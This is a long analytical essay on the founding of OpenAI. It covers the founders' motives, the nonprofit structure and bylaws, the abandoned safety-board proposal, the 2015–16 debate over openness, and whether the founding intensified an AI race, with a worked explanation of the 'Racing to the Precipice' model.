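Sutskever's testimony that he turned down $6 million from Google is more useful because it concerns 2015 and he was not a defendant. Greed is a poor explanation of that choice, but we can't tell from the testimony whether he feared Google or wanted to direct his own laboratory.

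In her January order, the judge listed as undisputed that the founders had concluded after months of discussion that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. But the phrase comes from Altman's first email, sent before those discussions, and neither side had a reason to contest that account. Both needed the founding to look noble, Musk so that he could accuse the others of betraying it and OpenAI so that it could say it had stayed true to its original purpose.

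### Do the quarrels of 2017 reveal the motives of 2015?

The quarrels are weak evidence of Brockman's and Sutskever's motives for joining. In 2015 OpenAI had nothing to own, and running an eight-person laboratory was not a prize. In September 2017 they told Musk and Altman that they had been careless about the implications of control because it had seemed "so hubristic" to consider what success would mean. If they still weren't thinking seriously about who would control AGI after nearly two years of work, they probably hadn't joined to control it.

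Altman seems to have changed his mind about running the laboratory. In June 2015 he wanted to govern it and have somebody else run it. By 2017 he wanted to be chief executive, and Musk's plan would have given him a board seat. He may have hidden his ambition at first, but more likely the job had become more attractive. OpenAI had about 55 people by July 2017, its program beat the best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in August, and its founders were discussing investments of hundreds of millions of dollars.

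Musk changed least, and his demand for a majority in 2017 was consistent with his earlier behavior. He had tried to keep DeepMind out of Page's hands in 2013, asked about governance in 2015 and taken Altman off the lease in 2016. But he wanted control of nearly everything he paid for, including his car and rocket companies, so that desire cannot explain why he chose to pay for an AI laboratory in 2015. His fear of AI and of Google explains that choice much better, and his desire for control explains the terms he wanted.

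According to PBS, Musk testified that his views on Altman and the other co-founders had gone through three phases. His anger in September 2017 is therefore a poor guide to what he hoped for in November 2015, when he wrote about a "great team."

### Evidence against ambition

The founders' choice of a nonprofit is strong evidence that getting rich was not their main motive in 2015. Altman ran a firm that specialised in starting ordinary companies, and Musk suggested on 20 November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. They still formed a nonprofit that was not "organized for the private gain of any person". This is much weaker evidence against a desire for power, because a nonprofit has no shareholders who can vote out its directors, and in Altman's plan the directors would have chosen their own colleagues.

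Altman later passed up shares in the for-profit arm. In August 2018 he told Musk by email that he probably wouldn't take any equity, that he wasn't doing this for the money, and that he liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable other than AGI. In October 2022 he texted Musk that he had no equity and never had. Brockman's $30 billion gives a rough idea of what that cost him. Yet the sacrifice would have looked smaller to someone who expected to succeed. The document that Altman sent with his 2018 email warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. A person who believes that would rather run the company than own part of it, and Brockman and Sutskever had been puzzled by how much Altman wanted the title.

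Musk gave $38 million and received no shares. OpenAI says it offered him equity in the for-profit arm several times and he declined. In March 2019 he asked Altman to state explicitly that he had no financial interest in it. After leaving the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more for office space, making the last payment in September 2020. He no longer had a vote, so a desire for control can't easily explain these payments. But he had made himself liable for the lease, and Neuralink was using the same building, so he was partly meeting an ordinary obligation.

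Even Musk's lawsuit was not simply an attempt to get rich. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reported that Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him. But he also wanted OpenAI's leaders removed, which would have helped his own AI company.

### Can fear and ambition be separated?

Fear alone could lead a man to demand 51% of the shares. If he sincerely believes that whoever controls AGI may control the world, and that Page or Hassabis would use it badly, he will want someone else to control it, and the person whose intentions he trusts most is probably himself. Zilis gave almost this explanation in August 2017, when she wrote to Birchall that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely". Both of them worked for Musk, so she had little need to make his motives sound better than they were.

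Musk's worry also moved to whoever seemed likely to get AGI, which in 2015 was DeepMind. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". In May 2023 he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". This pattern is what we would expect whether he objected to all concentrated power or to any but his own.

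A person who learns he can't be in charge should support the next best rival to Google if he mainly fears Google, even if the people running it annoy him, but leave and build his own if he mainly wants control. Musk faced this choice after September 2017. In January 2018 he endorsed Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which he ran. When the others declined, he resigned from the board, and he and Zilis texted about moving three or four of OpenAI's people to Tesla. He told her there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI".

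Moving researchers from OpenAI to Tesla looks more like ambition than fear, because Musk was weakening a laboratory that he had helped to start as a counterweight to Google. But he had also concluded that OpenAI would certainly fail without far more money, and Karpathy had argued that a poor laboratory that published its research might help Google "for free". If they were right, moving the researchers to a richer company was the sensible response to the threat, though Musk thought that even Tesla had only a small chance of countering Google. According to OpenAI, he told the staff at his farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, which he would not have needed to say if he wanted them to fail.

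Altman did not face the same choice in these years. He opposed a company that Musk would control, and then Musk left. He could have opposed it out of principle or because he wanted to run it himself. In the messages released so far, Altman never answers the question of whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. The day after it was asked, he wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. A day later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages "childish at times", and wanted ten days away to decide how much he still wished to work with them.

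## Was the founding rushed, and did haste harm its decisions?

OpenAI's founders talked for about six months and then settled nearly everything that mattered in three weeks. One or two of the laboratory's early weaknesses probably date from those three weeks. But most of them lasted for months or years after the rush ended, so haste probably didn't cause them.

### What would count as haste?

A step that the founders skipped is a sign of haste only if they skipped it for lack of time. They may also have skipped it because they didn't know about it or didn't care, so a badly drafted document is weak evidence of haste by itself. What they did later is better evidence, because people who skip a step for lack of time usually go back to it when things calm down, while those who never thought it important don't.

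The common account is also right only if the time pressure came from DeepMind. In the released emails, nobody explains the choice of 11 December. DeepMind's victory over the European Go champion was still secret, so it can't have determined the date unless Musk had heard about it privately. The pressure we know about that day came from recruiting. Sutskever had only just agreed to join, and Altman expected DeepMind, as a competing employer, to make counteroffers.

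### A weekend to choose a legal form

Altman and Musk agreed on an outline on 24 June. In the emails released so far, they did not start on the legal details for another 149 days, about three-quarters of the time the founding took.

On Friday 20 November, Musk objected within two hours to Altman's plan for a nonprofit called YC AI. He wanted the organization to be independent of YC and thought it was probably better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company, which can sell shares and pay its staff in them.

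He then changed his mind and, in an exchange listed by The Verge, probably from that Sunday, suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity. It would eventually try to earn more than it spent, but keep any surplus in reserve.

No released email gives Musk's reason. He had just had a good call with Brockman, who may have persuaded him. Musk seems to have considered the question for only a weekend. This is the clearest sign of haste in the founding, because the legal form would determine how the laboratory could raise money, who could own it and who could sue over it.

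The switch may have done harm, since the arrangement he dropped resembles the one OpenAI eventually adopted. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls. If the founders had started with a company and a nonprofit side by side, they might have avoided the 2017 negotiations and possibly the lawsuit.

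But another month of discussion might well have led to the same decision to start a nonprofit. Altman had suggested one in his first email, so Musk's change of mind that weekend returned the founders to a plan they had had for six months. The nonprofit also helped them recruit, because an ordinary company that paid less than Google would have had little to offer, and they did not yet believe they would need billions of dollars.

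Musk later complained that the nonprofit the founders had set up was too slow. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because "sense of urgency is not as high".

### What did the founding certificate promise?

On 8 December, Jonathan Levy, probably the YC lawyer whom Altman had copied in on 20 November, registered OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware. The name is better evidence of hurry than the drafts of the announcement's opening that Musk and Altman exchanged that day. Musk had still been suggesting "the Open AI Institute" five days before the registration, whereas rewriting a press release three days before publication is normal.

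Accounts disagree about what the founders promised in the certificate of incorporation. According to The Verge, a trial exhibit dated 8 December 2015 gives OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The exhibit also mentions safe development and research on safety policy.

The copy that OpenAI sent to California's charity regulator as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) is quite different. It bears Delaware's stamp for 2:22 p.m. on 8 December 2015. In this version, the company's purpose is to pay for work on AI technology, from research through to distribution, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Lenz, an automated fact-checking site, quotes the same purpose from a copy in the court record.

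The Verge was probably describing a later amendment. Its wording nearly matches the mission in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, as reproduced by EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia. A restated Delaware certificate also has to give the date of the original filing, which would explain the confusion.

The original wording changes the picture of what the founders cared about enough to write down, because it includes openness but mentions neither AGI nor safety. Altman had written in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The words "when applicable" left plenty of room for exceptions to openness, and the later version replaced "open source" with a promise to "distribute" the technology.

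### Paperwork after the launch

In a tenth-anniversary post that Lenz quotes, OpenAI said it "didn't officially get started" until early January 2016. The dates in the 2017 filing are consistent with that.

| Step | Date | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk disagree about the legal form | 20 November 2015 | 21 before |
| Levy registers the company | 8 December 2015 | 3 before |
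| Bylaws take effect | 4 January 2016 | 24 after |
| OpenAI receives its first assets | 7 January 2016 | 27 after |
| OpenAI applies for federal tax exemption | 1 September 2016 | 265 after |
| The tax authorities grant it | 3 November 2016 | 328 after |
| OpenAI registers with California's charity regulator | 28 August 2017 | 626 after |

OpenAI's bylaws, its internal rules, were almost certainly adapted from a standard form, because apart from the company's name nothing in their 11 pages suggests that it works on AI. They also contradict the certificate of incorporation, under which the corporation "shall not have any members". The bylaws make the directors its members and give only the members the power to elect directors. The mistake probably changed nothing, because the directors and the members were the same people, but a lawyer should easily have caught it.

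The tax exemption did cause trouble. The company had existed for seven months when Birchall told Musk that OpenAI had no entity to receive his money. In fact it lacked tax-exempt status, so the money went through YC's nonprofit, YC Org. "I'm not sure why they have taken so long to apply", Birchall complained.

He had a point. OpenAI applied for tax exemption 268 days after Levy registered it, which was longer than the founding had taken, and the tax authorities then took only nine weeks. If it had applied in January, Musk could probably have given directly by the spring. Even after the approval, gifts of $5 million in March and June 2017 went through YC Org. Altman also lent OpenAI $10 million, which the application listed among its assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

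A rush to launch could explain why the founders hadn't applied by 11 December, but not why they waited nearly nine more months. More likely, going through YC Org worked well enough that nobody treated the application as urgent. California required OpenAI to register within 30 days of receiving assets, and it missed that deadline by almost 19 months.

The filing also shows that Musk got little of the independence he had demanded. The company was legally separate from YC, but its president, Chris Clark, had also been treasurer of YC Org, and its secretary and treasurer was Levy. The form's list of directors and officers omits Sutskever, one of the three directors in Altman's plan, and seems to include no outsiders. Under the bylaws the president was also the chief executive, so Clark formally held that title at the existing nonprofit when Musk and Altman fell out in September 2017 over who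 would be chief executive of the planned company.

### What happened to the "second key"?

Two of Altman's proposals are good evidence that the founders had thought about danger before they launched OpenAI. He proposed a Safety Board with a "second key", a phrase that recalls the second officer who must turn a key before a missile can be fired, and a bylaw requiring the directors' consent to any dangerous release.

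The bylaws of 4 January contain neither safeguard. The only committee they required was an audit committee, once yearly revenue reached $2 million. The directors had authority over everything the company did, so a majority of them could have stopped a dangerous release if they had heard about it in time. But nobody had to ask them before releasing a program, whereas every contract, however small, needed the approval of the board or of somebody it had authorised.

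The clause may have survived elsewhere. Altman had also planned to refer to it in the researchers' employment contracts, and the directors could have passed a separate resolution, but no such contract or resolution has become public. OpenAI built a safety team in its first year, according to the 2016 tax return that The Verge lists, but a safety team can study a danger without having the power to stop a release.

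The bylaw would have been a weak protection anyway. Only the members could amend the bylaws, and the members were the directors, so the people it was meant to restrain could have repealed it. OpenAI also had nothing dangerous to release in 2016. The bylaw would have been more useful years later, when OpenAI had powerful systems and reasons to sell them. Staff would then have needed the directors' consent, and the directors would have had to grant or refuse it on the record.

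OpenAI eventually set up something similar. It formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and another senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, had left (Fortune, 2024). Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Altman sat on the committee, which could only make recommendations. According to Fortune (2024), he left it that September and it gained the power to delay launches. He had proposed the second key, with himself as one of its holders, almost nine years earlier.

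Haste is a poor explanation for the missing safeguards. The directors could have amended the bylaws at any time, but OpenAI sent California the January 2016 version, unchanged, in August 2017. The founders probably thought such safeguards were premature for a laboratory that was teaching programs to play games. That was understandable but unwise, because people accept limits on their power much more easily before they have that power.

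### How definite was the research plan?

When OpenAI launched, its founders had a much clearer idea of whom to hire than of what those people would do. EncycloReader, citing Wired, reports that Brockman met Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and drew up a list of the best researchers in the field. Nine of them joined in December 2015, and the lab initially worked out of Brockman's living room.

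Musk and Altman gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy that month. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes the main exchanges. Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence. In those exchanges, they were definite about who should have such a system but did not say how they would build it.

OpenAI's plans were still vague early in 2016. In a February email calling for urgency, which OpenAI has published, Musk asked for "something significant in the next 6 to 9 months". It had to impress talented people elsewhere, but he did not specify the subject. In March, Brockman wrote in draft answers for a Wired fact checker that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers", and that OpenAI was building an organisation that could look for them.

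The plan was more concrete by September. ABC News reports that OpenAI told the tax authorities it would train a program to solve a wide variety of games, build a robot to do housework, and develop technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. The last of these fairly describes what ChatGPT later did. By the end of the year OpenAI had 52 employees and had published nearly half a dozen papers.

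The founders needed about nine months after the launch to produce a list of projects. Research laboratories often hire good people first and let them choose the problems, so this delay is less alarming than it would be in a company with a product to ship. Sutskever's February list of unsolved problems shows that nobody knew how to build AGI, and a few more months of planning in 2015 would not have changed that.

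### The argument against openness

The founders' policy of openness is the best test of whether haste harmed their judgment, because they announced it clearly, knowledgeable people criticized it within days, and the founders' private response has since become public.

After six months of discussion, Altman's public position on openness was less cautious than the one he had started with. In his June 2015 plan, which The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reproduces, he wanted "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". By December he was telling Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He said the AI would be "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google".

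Levy asked whether OpenAI's work would help a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor, but nobody could stop a single AI far more powerful than anything else.

Alexander replied on 17 December, six days after the launch. He thought that Musk and Altman were worrying about the wrong doctor. Dr. Evil can at least control his AI. Alexander was more afraid of a "Dr. Amoral", who has no wish to hurt anyone but won't spend years on testing. His argument goes roughly like this:

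1. Testing takes time, so a careless developer will beat an equally capable careful one.
2. The careful developer can win only with a lead, which he might get if the best researchers join him.
3. If he publishes his work, he gives his lead to the careless developer.
4. In a hard takeoff, nobody will have time to correct the careless developer's mistake.

Suppose a careful team is two years ahead of a careless rival and needs 18 months for testing. If it keeps its work secret, it finishes testing six months before the rival catches up. If it publishes and the rival can copy the work in three months, the rival finishes 15 months before the testing ends. These numbers are invented, but after publication the rival finishes first whenever copying takes less time than testing.

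Alexander illustrated the point with a parable in which some idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but any mistake in making it destroys half the world. They post the instructions to every household, and a week later everyone is dead.

Alexander also questioned whether the founders needed openness to stop Google. If AI develops slowly, governments will have time to regulate a monopolist or break it up, as they threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI develops so fast that one company could overpower a government, publishing the research would give that power to the worst people too. Openness helps most if AI is easy to control and advances too fast for regulators but slowly enough for competitors to catch up. Alexander wanted the founders to explain why they expected those conditions. He did not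 want Larry Page to rule the world, but he thought that would be much better than extinction.

This is a strong reply to Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI, but it relies on two assumptions that people can reasonably reject. One is a hard takeoff. Alexander argued for it by analogy with evolution, which took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, then only tens of thousands of years to get to nuclear weapons. But that last step came largely from people accumulating knowledge over many generations rather than from better brains, so it is poor evidence that a slightly smarter machine would suddenly become far more powerful.

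The other assumption is that Dr. Amoral can use what he downloads. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need very large-scale computing. In that case, the danger would come from rich companies and governments rather than anyone with a laptop. Hibbard wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects and thought open research would help.

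His point looks better now than it did then, since OpenAI decided in 2017 that AGI would cost billions. But it applies mainly to published ideas. A developer that releases a finished system has already paid for the training, and whoever downloads the system needs far less computing power to run it than the training took. Alexander's parable of the bomb fits a released system much better than a published paper.

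People who worried about AI disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis posted by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

### Hassabis's email and the 48-minute reply

On 2 January 2016, Hassabis made the same argument to Musk in an email that The Verge attributes to him. He warned that the founders' approach "may increase the risk to the world", linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

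Hassabis was a competitor, so his motives were mixed, but that does not affect whether his argument was right. His competitive interests gave him some reason to keep quiet, because a laboratory that publishes everything does free research for its rivals, as Karpathy pointed out to Musk two years later. They also gave him reason to object, because openness was attracting recruits whom DeepMind wanted and making Google look secretive.

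The founders' whole written response to the most serious objection anyone had made to their policy took about an hour. Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, apparently within six minutes. Sutskever answered 48 minutes later, and Musk wrote "Yup" five minutes after that. If Musk replied to Hassabis, the reply has not been made public.

Alexander's post had been public for 16 days and they had discussed Dr. Evil before, so their answer was probably less hasty than it sounds. It had also not changed eleven weeks later, as an improvised answer probably would have. In a draft for Wired on 21 March, Brockman wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He still promised to give away "all the benefits". Musk replied that this sounded good.

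Sutskever accepted the danger and proposed that the laboratory become less open as it got closer to building AI. But in a hard takeoff, researchers may not know they are close. His policy works well if progress is gradual, but in that case Alexander's objection was less worrying to begin with.

Sutskever also did not suggest what sign should make OpenAI start withholding its work, or who would decide, though the founders already had an answer to the second question. Alexander had ended his post hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and Altman had described one to Musk four weeks before. The bylaws took effect two days after Sutskever's email and did not include that process.

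Twenty-two days after the launch, Sutskever also reinterpreted the name, explaining that the "Open" in OpenAI referred to sharing the benefits and not necessarily the science.

### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom gave the most careful treatment of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper that was circulating by August 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about its code, scientific findings, data, safety methods, capabilities or goals, and that these kinds of openness have different effects.

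He thought openness was mostly good in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. But he expected the effect to be small, because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences and released some of their software. OpenAI was more unusual for making openness part of its brand than for what it published.

Bostrom's long-term concern was that openness could shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose a safety method delays a project by six months. A developer with a year's lead can use it and still finish first. If openness about code and science cuts the lead to three months, the developer must choose between using the method and finishing first. This concern applies even if there is no Dr. Amoral and everyone in the field is fairly responsible. It also doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, only on a few developers being close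 together when powerful AI arrives.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. He thought the desirability of other kinds of openness might depend on whose welfare counts. Faster progress helps people alive today, while a higher risk of catastrophe matters more to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might live in the future.

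His distinctions suggest a better policy than the one Altman described to Levy. OpenAI could have promised to publish its safety research and plans, and to decide about everything else case by case. This policy would have been less exciting to announce, but the founders could have worked it out in 2015, since Altman's June email already contained half of it.

It might also have attracted fewer researchers. Bostrom noted that the ablest young researchers want to publish because it shows off their skill, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a self-interested reason to be open. Sutskever had given the same reason privately. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay, argues that by sharing its results, OpenAI made it easier for less careful competitors to appear.

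### What OpenAI did about openness

OpenAI's formal promises did not include Brockman's reservation of March 2016. In its tax application that September, it wrote that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission" and promised to release software under open source licences. According to ABC News, OpenAI also told the tax authorities that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", although Brockman had told Musk in May that they might earn revenue one day.

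OpenAI had nine months to think about those statements, and nobody was rushing it. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told ABC News that the application looked typical. He also saw nothing wrong with OpenAI changing its plans later, as long as it reported the change, which it had.

OpenAI did become less open, as Sutskever had predicted, but safety was not the only reason. In September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model it had built that year. Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Altman told him privately that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that OpenAI would still let everyone use the model through its online service. Musk answered that OpenAI should "at least change the name". The Decoder reports that Musk made a similar complaint about GPT-4 in his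 lawsuit, saying OpenAI kept it secret for commercial reasons rather than for safety.

Musk had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI could stop sharing its science, so he was in a weak position to complain about secrecy itself. He had a better case against the reason for it, because Sutskever had written in his email that work should be withheld because of danger, whereas the exclusive licence was a way to raise money.

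Nothing suggests that OpenAI's early papers led to the disaster Alexander feared. The harm we can identify is smaller. Altman had publicly promised more openness than the founders meant, and they named the company after the promise, so every later decision to withhold something looked like a betrayal.

### Did urgency cause these weaknesses?

Alexander suspected that haste had harmed OpenAI's decisions. He could not understand why people who had read Bostrom would choose openness, and he had heard from people in the field that competition was intensifying. To him the project seemed "more like an act of desperation", a gamble by careful people who feared that they could not keep up otherwise. This was a guess, but he made it in 2015, before any lawsuit gave people a motive to shape accounts of the founding.

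He was probably half right. Fear of Google did shape the openness policy, because openness was the most obvious way to be unlike Google. Altman drew this contrast in the interview with Levy, and Musk had drawn it in private when he proposed the name "Freemind". But this influence did not depend on haste. With another year, the founders would still have wanted to be the opposite of DeepMind and would still have needed something to offer researchers whom they could not pay as much as Google did.

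The lack of a written gift agreement with Musk may have been the most harmful gap. He had insisted on settling governance before he paid, but the bylaws gave him one vote and let the other members remove him as a director without giving a reason. OpenAI also kept complete control over how it used contributions, unless its directors decided otherwise in a particular case. If Musk wanted his money to carry conditions beyond those in the certificate, he needed such an agreement. Large donors often sign one, and a lawyer can draft it in days. Musk pledged $60 million in February 2016 and made his first recorded gift in May, so he had about three months to get one. Ten years later the parties went to trial over what he had been promised.

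Lack of time doesn't explain why Musk's money came without conditions. He seems to have trusted his co-founders, and they had no reason to suggest any. Startup founders often use standard documents, announce early and fix problems later, which is sensible when the worst outcome is a failed company. Altman ran a firm that taught founders to work this way. Both men knew much more about companies than about charities. A founder who gets a company's structure wrong can usually buy people out or reorganise, whereas a charity's assets are permanently committed to its purpose.

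Haste explains a few things better than these alternatives do. The founders chose the name "OpenAI" in a few days, and it has embarrassed the company ever since. The contradiction between the certificate and the bylaws looks like the result of hurrying, or of copying a template. Musk's weekend change of mind over the legal structure is the only hurried decision that might have had large consequences, and even there the founders went back to Altman's original idea. If they had waited until March 2016 to announce the laboratory, they would probably have created the same nonprofit with the same missing clause, perhaps under a less awkward name.

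## Did the founding of OpenAI start a race?

OpenAI's founders joined a competition that had already begun. In 2015 Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending heavily on AI and fighting over the same few researchers. The founding made this competition more hostile and probably sped it up by a year or two. But the best evidence of a race, as opposed to ordinary competition, concerns Google in the winter of 2022–23, seven years after the founding, and the founders had not foreseen most of what happened in between.

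### What the critics say

Eliezer Yudkowsky has worked on the dangers of AI for more than 20 years, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In 2021 he wrote that "the 'OpenAI' launch trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that anything else its founders did in their lives was negligible compared with this harm.

When Musk attended a conference about the risk of an AI disaster, Yudkowsky hoped that a powerful person was at last taking the problem seriously. The result was OpenAI, which Yudkowsky called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything" in a 2023 podcast interview. Like Alexander, he objected to openness, but he also thought the founders were wrong to focus on who would get AI when nobody knew how to build a powerful AI that would reliably do what any owner wanted. If he was right, a nonprofit was about as likely as Google to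 cause a catastrophe, and a second laboratory only brought it closer. He has also complained that Musk turned the subject into a quarrel about ownership when people in the field were starting to cooperate.

Some people who read the founders' emails in 2024 reached a milder version of the same conclusion. One thought that Musk had greatly intensified a contest in which DeepMind had had no real competitor, and that he and Page might have avoided this by talking a little more clearly. Another doubted that clearer talk would have helped, because a man like Musk would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead.

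*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI's "very existence makes an arms race with DeepMind more likely" if the two laboratories' research leads towards AI far beyond human ability, but that the founding did much less harm if their methods reach their limits long before that. The condition is sensible, and people still disagree about whether it holds.

Musk now partly agrees with his critics. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he said that he had created OpenAI "as essentially a counterweight to Google", and that Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI and become the leader in AI. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI", he said, though he hadn't meant them to. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that he could either be sad about it or join the club.

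Musk's admission of harm is somewhat credible because it does not help his lawsuit. But it also gives him credit for two of the leading companies in the field and excuses him for starting a third. His two claims are hard to reconcile, because his choice could have made a large difference only if a slower option existed, yet he says every option led to faster AI.

### How a second team adds danger

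*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described the danger mathematically two years before OpenAI's founding. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks that a competitor's success would be as bad as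 a disaster.

A team on its own has no reason to cut precautions, because it will finish first anyway. In a race between two teams where µ and *e* are both 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each wins half the time if both begin with complete safety.

Suppose one team considers cutting its safety from 1 to 0.99. This raises its chance of finishing first by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff because it places no value on the other team's success. But its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and the other team has the same reason to do so. As both keep cutting, winning becomes worth less to them because it more often ends in disaster. They stop when safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from another small cut would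 be equal. The chance of disaster has then risen from zero to 50%, although neither team wanted a disaster or was careless by nature.

If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The table gives some values for µ = 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if enmity is 1 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
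| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |

When enmity between teams is high, adding a second team raises the risk by 50 percentage points, while adding a sixth raises it by only three. So the charge against OpenAI depends heavily on how many serious competitors Google already had.

The risk added by a second team also depends on how much each team would dislike the other winning. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team adds no risk. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news", which means high enmity, so in this model the fear that made him want a second laboratory would also make that laboratory dangerous.

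Knowledge can also make disaster more likely. If the two teams in the example know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. It means that a laboratory that publishes its progress may add to the danger even if nobody copies its work.

In the model, adding a team sometimes makes disaster less likely. When ability matters much more than taking risks, and each team knows only its own ability, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and adding a team makes a weak winner less likely. With µ (the importance of ability relative to risk-taking) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.6%. Another team can therefore be a useful counterweight, but mainly where the situation was already fairly safe.

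The model shows how competition can make two careful teams dangerous, but it leaves out Musk's main worry. It assumes that a team without competitors takes every precaution, and Musk did not trust Page to do that at Google.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race where they choose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players had far less at stake than the head of an AI laboratory, but the result suggests looking for unsafe development at companies whose leaders believed they were losing, as OpenAI's did in 2018 and Google's did in late 2022.

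### Who was already competing?

Google had two strong AI groups in 2015, having started Google Brain in 2011 and later bought DeepMind. Facebook had opened a research laboratory in 2013, and Baidu had opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014 under Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google Brain. Six days after OpenAI's launch, before OpenAI had published anything, a post on Slate Star Codex treated progress in AI as a race between a careful developer and a careless one.

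Critics can reply that these companies wanted better products and more prestige, whereas DeepMind had declared that it wanted to build AGI. If only laboratories with that aim count, OpenAI was close to being the second team rather than the fifth. This is the best argument that its founding started a race. But a company that wants better products needs the same researchers, chips and methods, and it can adopt the goal of AGI once that begins to look achievable.

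*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey came five years after OpenAI's founding, so some of these programmes may have been imitating it. The count also gives little indication of how many were strong enough to worry Google.

Sutskever's progress report to Musk and Brockman in July 2017 is more useful, because he was trying to measure serious competitors. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. Earlier that year Google had used about a hundred times the normal amount of computing to find a better design for one program. Facebook had learned to train a single program on 256 chips with little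 waste. Sutskever reported these as things OpenAI would have to match. In 2017, at least, OpenAI was following Google and Facebook in the move to greater computing power.

He also expected the hardware for this kind of AI to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, which was too optimistic. But if the cost of a given amount of computing had only halved each year, an experiment that cost $100 million in 2017 would have cost about $3 million in 2022, which many companies could have paid. So cheaper computing would have brought in competitors even if Altman had never written to Musk.

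### Losing to Google

OpenAI turned to large investors after concluding that it was losing. After the fight over control in September 2017, the founders went back to the nonprofit and needed donors. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman thought tens of millions were likely and was unsure about more, according to a summary that Zilis sent Musk.

Altman also told Zilis that Holden Karnofsky had disliked the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about the dangers of AI, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Altman suggested $100 million, though Karnofsky had not firmly committed to anything. Four months later, Karpathy guessed that DeepMind was spending about half a billion dollars a year, about five times the amount Altman had suggested.

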